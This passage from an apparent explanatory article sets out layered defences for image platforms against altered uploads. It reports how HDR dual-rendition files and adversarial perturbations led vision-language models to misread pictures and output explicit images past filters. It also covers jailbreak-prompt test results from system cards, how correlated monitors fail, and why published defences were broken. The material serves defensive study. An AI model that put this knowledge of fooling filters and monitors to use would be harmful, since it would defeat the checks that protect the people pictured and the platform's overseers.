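If an image filter flags a picture and the assistant then agrees to edit it, the platform should keep the flag in place. A refusal can count as evidence against a picture, but an acceptance shouldn't count in its favor. In the earlier odds calculation, this means multiplying the odds by 1 after an acceptance instead of by 1/49. This is nearly correct for skilled evaders, for whom the right multiplier was 0.92.

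It is far from correct for ordinary users, which is the rule's drawback. In the same calculation, an accepted picture from an ordinary user had only a 2 percent chance of breaking the platform's rules, so reviewers who received every such picture would look at 49 permitted ones for each violation. A platform can reduce this work by first running the pictures through a second automatic check, preferably one that doesn't share the assistant's image encoder.

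The rule prevents the problem Zhang and colleagues describe, in which a deceived model counteracts the signals from other filters. It does not help when no filter gives a warning, as in their nudity test.

The same caution applies to models that remove items from human review queues, as Meta's do. Before using such a model, a platform should test it on disguised images as well as ordinary ones.

### Check the picture that people will see

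Converting every upload to a single standard image protects against files with two renditions, but it reduces HDR quality. It also protects against the older transparency attack, because every viewer then sees the same image.

A platform that wants to keep HDR can run its filters on both renditions. This would have caught the sexual images in the November 2026 tests. It would miss a file whose renditions are both harmless but contradict each other, for example by showing two different email addresses. Shen and colleagues therefore built a check that compares the two renditions.

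The check first removes the brightness differences that HDR normally produces, which would otherwise cause it to flag genuine HDR photographs. It then measures how well the remaining patterns of edges and colour in the two renditions correlate in each small area, and subtracts the correlation from 1. An area scores 0 if the renditions match and 1 if they are unrelated. The file's score is the highest score of any area, so a changed price raises it even if thousands of other areas are unchanged. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.48, using 220 harmless HDR pictures.

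They then tested the check on 600 attack files. In 200, the HDR rendition was a completely different colour picture. In another 200, it differed only in a detail such as a price or an email address, and the last 200 hid a grey picture behind a white one. The check flagged all 600. It also flagged one of 134 unedited photographs from eight phone models, a false-alert rate of 0.75 percent.

The estimated false alert rate of 0.75 percent rests on a single false alert, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.02 to 4.1 percent. For a platform that receives 10 million HDR photographs a day, the estimate is 75,000 false alerts daily, with a range of about 1,900 to 409,000. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the test photographs came from the galleries of two phone-review sites and may not resemble what people upload after editing. A platform could easily narrow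 the range by running the check on 10,000 of its own HDR photographs. If the check flagged 75 of them, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.6 to 0.9 percent.

The platform could manage even 75,000 alerts a day if it responded to each one automatically. It could discard the HDR rendition and show everyone the standard one, which its filters have already checked. A false alert would then make a user's picture somewhat less bright, and no reviewer would have to look at it.

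An attacker who knows about the check may try to stay below its threshold. Shen and colleagues made 100 such attempts, each with different text in the two renditions, and one succeeded. That is a good result for a first test, but other researchers have had little time to attack the method.

These measures don't help with words hidden in ordinary pixels, because everyone already receives the same picture. Detecting them requires a checker that examines the picture at several scales, like the systems described earlier.

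### Check the finished picture

An output check should help against an altered upload. The image generator draws new pixels, so the output filter should receive a plainly prohibited picture.

The May 2026 nudity test shows that this isn't enough. The researchers asked for a cartoon version of each photograph, and OpenAI's model returned explicit cartoons despite the company's output check.

The cartoon style may be part of the reason, since a filter trained mainly on photographs could be poor at recognising drawn nudity. An engineer can test this by submitting only the finished cartoons to the output filter. If the filter blocks them, the fault is probably in how the product uses the filter. If it allows them, the filter needs more training on drawings or the rule needs rewriting.

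A platform could also compare the assistant's description of the upload with a description of the result. In the nudity test, the models apparently misidentified the upload as a harmless object and then returned an image of a naked person. That mismatch is suspicious even when neither picture triggers a filter. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but they recommend encouraging models to explain their reasoning so that users can spot the deception. The comparison would raise false alarms whenever a user asked for a new subject, and it would fail if the alteration survived into the output and made the second description wrong too.

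Output checks waste the compute used to generate each picture they block. Help Net Security notes that models that reason about a written policy also need more compute and time than fixed classifiers.

### What OpenAI's layers catch

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 gives unusually detailed results for the company's own checks, including a test with 3,112 prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and used the consensus. The company ran many of the prompts more than once in thinking mode because that mode produced few violating pictures.

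| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The share of all generated pictures that broke the rules and escaped both checks was almost identical in the two modes, at 0.87 percent in standard mode and 0.84 percent in thinking mode. The figure in the last row is three times as high for thinking mode, but that mode produces far fewer violating pictures, because OpenAI trained it to turn prohibited requests into safe ones. The violations that remain are presumably subtler and harder to catch.

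*A Safety Report*, from the outside testers XSafeAI, found a similar difference between companies. Google's Nano Banana Pro tends to soften risky requests, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 relies on blocking them. On a public benchmark, Google's model produced safe results 52 percent of the time and ByteDance's 40 percent. When a request got past Seedream's filters, the picture tended to be highly toxic or disturbing. Training a generator to soften requests therefore limits the damage when a filter fails. It doesn't help much with a disguised upload, because there is nothing to soften if the model sees only a toy.

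OpenAI's later cards give the share of adversarial prompts that produced a prohibited image despite all the safeguards. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports 1.09 percent for the Sunburst model and 1.41 percent for Flare, compared with 1.64 percent for Images 2.0. These differences are not statistically significant. For Images 2.6, a test of 3,077 prompts found 1.72 percent for Sunburst and 2.14 percent for Flare, according to Arab 48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026). OpenAI says the overall differences from 2.5 are not significant either.

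Comparisons between the cards need care. The April card implies a rate of 0.87 percent for Images 2.0 in standard mode, while the September card gives 1.64 percent for the same product, and neither explains the gap. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed, and a change in any of these can evidently affect the rate as much as a new model can.

The September card also breaks the results down by subject. The last column of this table gives the number of prohibited pictures that got through, divided by the sum of that number and the number of blocked prompts. This roughly measures how often the safeguards failed when they were needed.

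| Sunburst 2.5 | Safe picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture got through | Failure rate of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |

In the first row, the filters blocked almost nine in ten prompts for sexual content, so an attack that disables them would remove nearly all the protection. For violence, the generator usually returned a safe picture anyway. The failure rates are approximate, partly because they come from very few pictures. The result for sexual content is consistent with a single picture in 193. OpenAI may also have blocked some prompts that would have produced safe pictures, which would make its safeguards look better than they are.

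These results provide little evidence about altered photographs. The 2.5 card groups image-based requests with religious figures and jailbreaks, and reports no separate result for the image-based requests. OpenAI's automated grader could also share weaknesses with the automated monitor it grades. If both misread a picture, the test would count it as safe.

The 2.6 card describes a new problem with Images 2.6, which can produce short animations. A sequence can break a rule even if every frame is harmless, so a filter that checks frames one at a time will miss the violation. Arab 48 reports that OpenAI set some stricter limits for animations than for still pictures, but acknowledged that violations involving motion remain hard to detect.

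### Make the checks fail on different pictures

Suppose a platform has two filters that each miss 20 percent of prohibited pictures. Out of 1,000 such pictures, the first filter misses 200. If the filters' mistakes are independent, the second misses 20 percent of those 200, so 40 pictures, or 4 percent of the 1,000, get through. If both filters fail on the same pictures, all 200 get through and the second filter adds no protection.

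Most real pairs are somewhere between these extremes. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two filters' mistakes, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*. A correlation of only 0.25 doubles that share from 4 to 8 percent.

OpenAI's prompt check and image check failed almost independently on ordinary adversarial prompts. In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7 percent of the violating pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8 percent. If the checks were independent, both would have missed 2.9 percent, or about 20 pictures. Both actually missed 27. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58. This is probably because one check reads words and the other examines a picture, so a misleading phrase doesn't affect both.

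Altered images are much more likely to get past several checks together, as they did with the two commercial nudity classifiers, so a second filter from another vendor may miss the same images as the first. A better addition is a check that uses different evidence, such as the finished picture, the text of the request or the account's history.

Engineers should measure what share of the first filter's misses the second filter catches, using disguised images as well as ordinary ones. A second filter that catches 95 percent of all prohibited images is still no use as a backup if it catches none of the ones the first filter misses.

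### Defences against altered pictures

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to make image models resist adversarial perturbations, with poor results. Zhang and colleagues write that new attacks quickly break most proposed defences, that other defences work only against a narrow set of attacks, and that current VLMs are still vulnerable to basic techniques from ten years ago.

Alterations often leave faint patterns that a detector can look for, but an attacker who knows about the detector can make evading it another goal of the calculation. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting altered images and got past all of them. The methods had worked in their inventors' tests because the attackers in those tests weren't trying to avoid detection.

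Other defences made an alteration hard to calculate but did not make the model's judgement any more reliable. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven had this flaw. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020, a group that included Florian Tramèr, one of Zhang's co-authors, circumvented 13 more, although the inventors of those defences had tried to test them against attackers who knew how they worked.

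Adversarial training has lasted better. The developer alters pictures during training and teaches the model to give the right answer anyway. In a 2017 study by Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT, a network trained this way classified about 46 percent of small test pictures correctly under a strong attack, while an ordinary network got almost none right. But the training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95 to 87 percent. On a platform, a loss like that would mean more wrongful blocks and more missed violations, in exchange for partial protection against an attack that may be rare. The protection is also weaker against changes that are larger than those used in training or of a different kind.

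Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee against small alterations to a picture. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no alteration below a certain size can change that answer. They measured size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and at least a share *p* of noisy copies receive the most common answer, the guarantee covers alterations up to *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the limit is about 0.64.

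That limit is small compared with the changes the attacks make. The earlier toy example changed each of a picture's 150,528 numbers by 0.01, which gives a size of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. This is six times the guaranteed limit, and the alterations in the May 2026 tests were larger. Smoothing might still stop some attacks beyond its limit, but this isn't guaranteed. It also takes much more computation, because a platform that used 100 noisy copies would have to run its filter 100 times for every upload.

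Recent work has concentrated on the image encoder, since so many systems depend on it. *Double Visual Defense* (2025), by Zeyu Wang and colleagues, used altered images throughout the encoder's original training instead of adding them afterwards. The researchers reported about 20 percent better resistance than the previous best encoders on a standard classification test, along with gains in captioning and answering questions about images. The 2026 comparison of more resistant encoders mentioned earlier found that attacks transferred poorly between groups of them. These results suggest that a platform could benefit from using a resistant encoder for its moderator and an ordinary one for its assistant. The moderator would then be harder to mislead and less likely to fail on the same pictures as the assistant.

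A resistant encoder is a reasonable investment for a large platform, but it isn't a solution yet. It still fails on some altered pictures, and the field's history suggests that the first published results will look better than later ones. Zhang and colleagues expect current VLMs to stay vulnerable in the near future and recommend making the system around the model more robust.

They also mention cryptographic signatures that tie a photograph to the camera that took it. These signatures could help show whether a news picture is authentic, but they wouldn't do much for moderation, because a genuine photograph of a stabbing can have a valid signature.

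### Use the same rule for everyone

Refusing to remove clothing from pictures of anyone, not only women, would end the evasion that worked on Grok's image model. Few people have a legitimate need for such edits, and a platform can serve those who do, such as swimwear shops and medical illustrators, through a separate service with verified customers and records of consent.

Rules about public figures are harder to make uniform. A platform can't refuse all edits to photographs of people, because people use image editors for much of that work. It can base the rule on the type of edit instead of the person's fame. If the rule bans turning anyone's photograph into a realistic scene of drunkenness or arrest, the model can protect politicians without having to recognise them. This would block some jokes between friends, and satirists would object with good reason, but it would also protect private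 individuals, whom a rule about public figures leaves out.

### Watch the account as well as the picture

A disguised picture may look ordinary to every filter, but the attempts that came before it often don't. The attacker in the earlier example, with a 5 percent success rate, needed 45 attempts for a 90 percent chance of getting one picture through. Suspending the account after ten failures cuts that chance to about 40 percent, and suspending it after five cuts it to 23 percent.

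Refused requests alone are a crude sign of an attack, because a medical illustrator may have many legitimate requests refused. Repeated uploads of nearly the same picture are a better sign. A perceptual hash can often group these uploads because they look alike to people, even when the assistant describes each one differently. An attacker can target the hash too, but the same alteration then has to work against both the hash and the assistant.

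OpenAI already combines signals in this way for biological misuse, feeding its image monitor's verdicts into the system that looks for continuing misuse. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says that the company monitors its services for attempts to sexualise children and that its child safety team reports all the child abuse material it finds.

Attackers can get around account limits in two ways. They can open new accounts, so the limits work best when accounts are hard to replace. They can also perfect a picture through the platform's developer interface or another company's model, then upload only the version that works. The platform should therefore count attempts through its app and developer interface together, but it cannot count those made on a competitor's service.

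### Don't publish automatically

Grok's edits spread widely because each accepted request immediately became a public post. A platform can instead return the picture privately and let the user decide whether to post it. The post then goes through the normal upload checks and comes from the user's account, which the platform can suspend. Charging for the feature, as X did in January, doesn't have this effect.

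This adds a step for everybody, including the great majority who make harmless pictures. A platform that finds this too burdensome can limit it to edits of photographs of real people. It can also leave a picture out of recommendations until it has passed a slower, more thorough check. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the reach of VLM outputs, or labelling them as possibly manipulated, if attacks like theirs appear in practice. A label helps when somebody might believe a false picture, but it doesn't help a person shown naked without consent.

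Holding pictures back also makes human review more practical. Suppose an assistant makes 10 million pictures a day and only one in a thousand reaches 10,000 viewers. If the platform reviews pictures just before they reach that many viewers, its reviewers have 10,000 pictures a day to examine instead of 10 million. They would catch the pictures that would have done the most damage by spreading widely, but not an intimate picture that someone sends to 30 classmates, so complaints from the people shown in pictures need a faster route.

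### Send people the right pictures

Because altered images can make a filter confidently wrong, some of the reviewers' time should go to pictures that every filter cleared.

Reviewing a random sample of accepted pictures measures the problem but does little to stop it. If 0.1 percent of 10 million accepted pictures break the rules, there are 10,000 violations, and reviewers who check 1,000 pictures at random will find about one. If they choose their 1,000 from a group in which 5 percent break the rules, they will find about 50. Promising groups include edits of real people, uploads that don't match the assistant's description, and pictures from accounts with many recent refusals. A platform needs both kinds of review, because targeted review finds only the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of.

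Reviewers also have to see what users see. For HDR files this means an HDR screen, or both renditions side by side.

### Remove and correct

When a prohibited picture gets through, the platform should delete the original post and use perceptual hashes to search for copies. Smaller companies don't have to build their own matching system for child abuse material. According to OpenAI, the Internet Watch Foundation offers eligible small businesses a matching service that needs little technical expertise.

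Provenance marks can help establish where a copy came from. OpenAI attaches metadata in an industry format called C2PA to its pictures, and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Metadata usually disappears when somebody takes a screenshot, and the watermark is meant to cover such cases. Neither mark shows whether a picture is permitted, and a platform's interface shouldn't suggest that it does.

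If the assistant makes a false statement about a picture, the people who read it need a correction. Zhang and colleagues propose that platforms build ways to spread such corrections. The platform knows which accounts saw the original answer, so it can show them the correction even if they don't return to the thread. A public correction about an intimate image could draw more attention to the victim, so it is better to notify that person privately and tell them what the platform has removed.

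The engineers then have to find out which layer failed and whether it failed on other pictures. It makes sense to check the same account's earlier uploads first, then other accepted pictures that resemble the one that got through. They should also add the case to the platform's regular tests.
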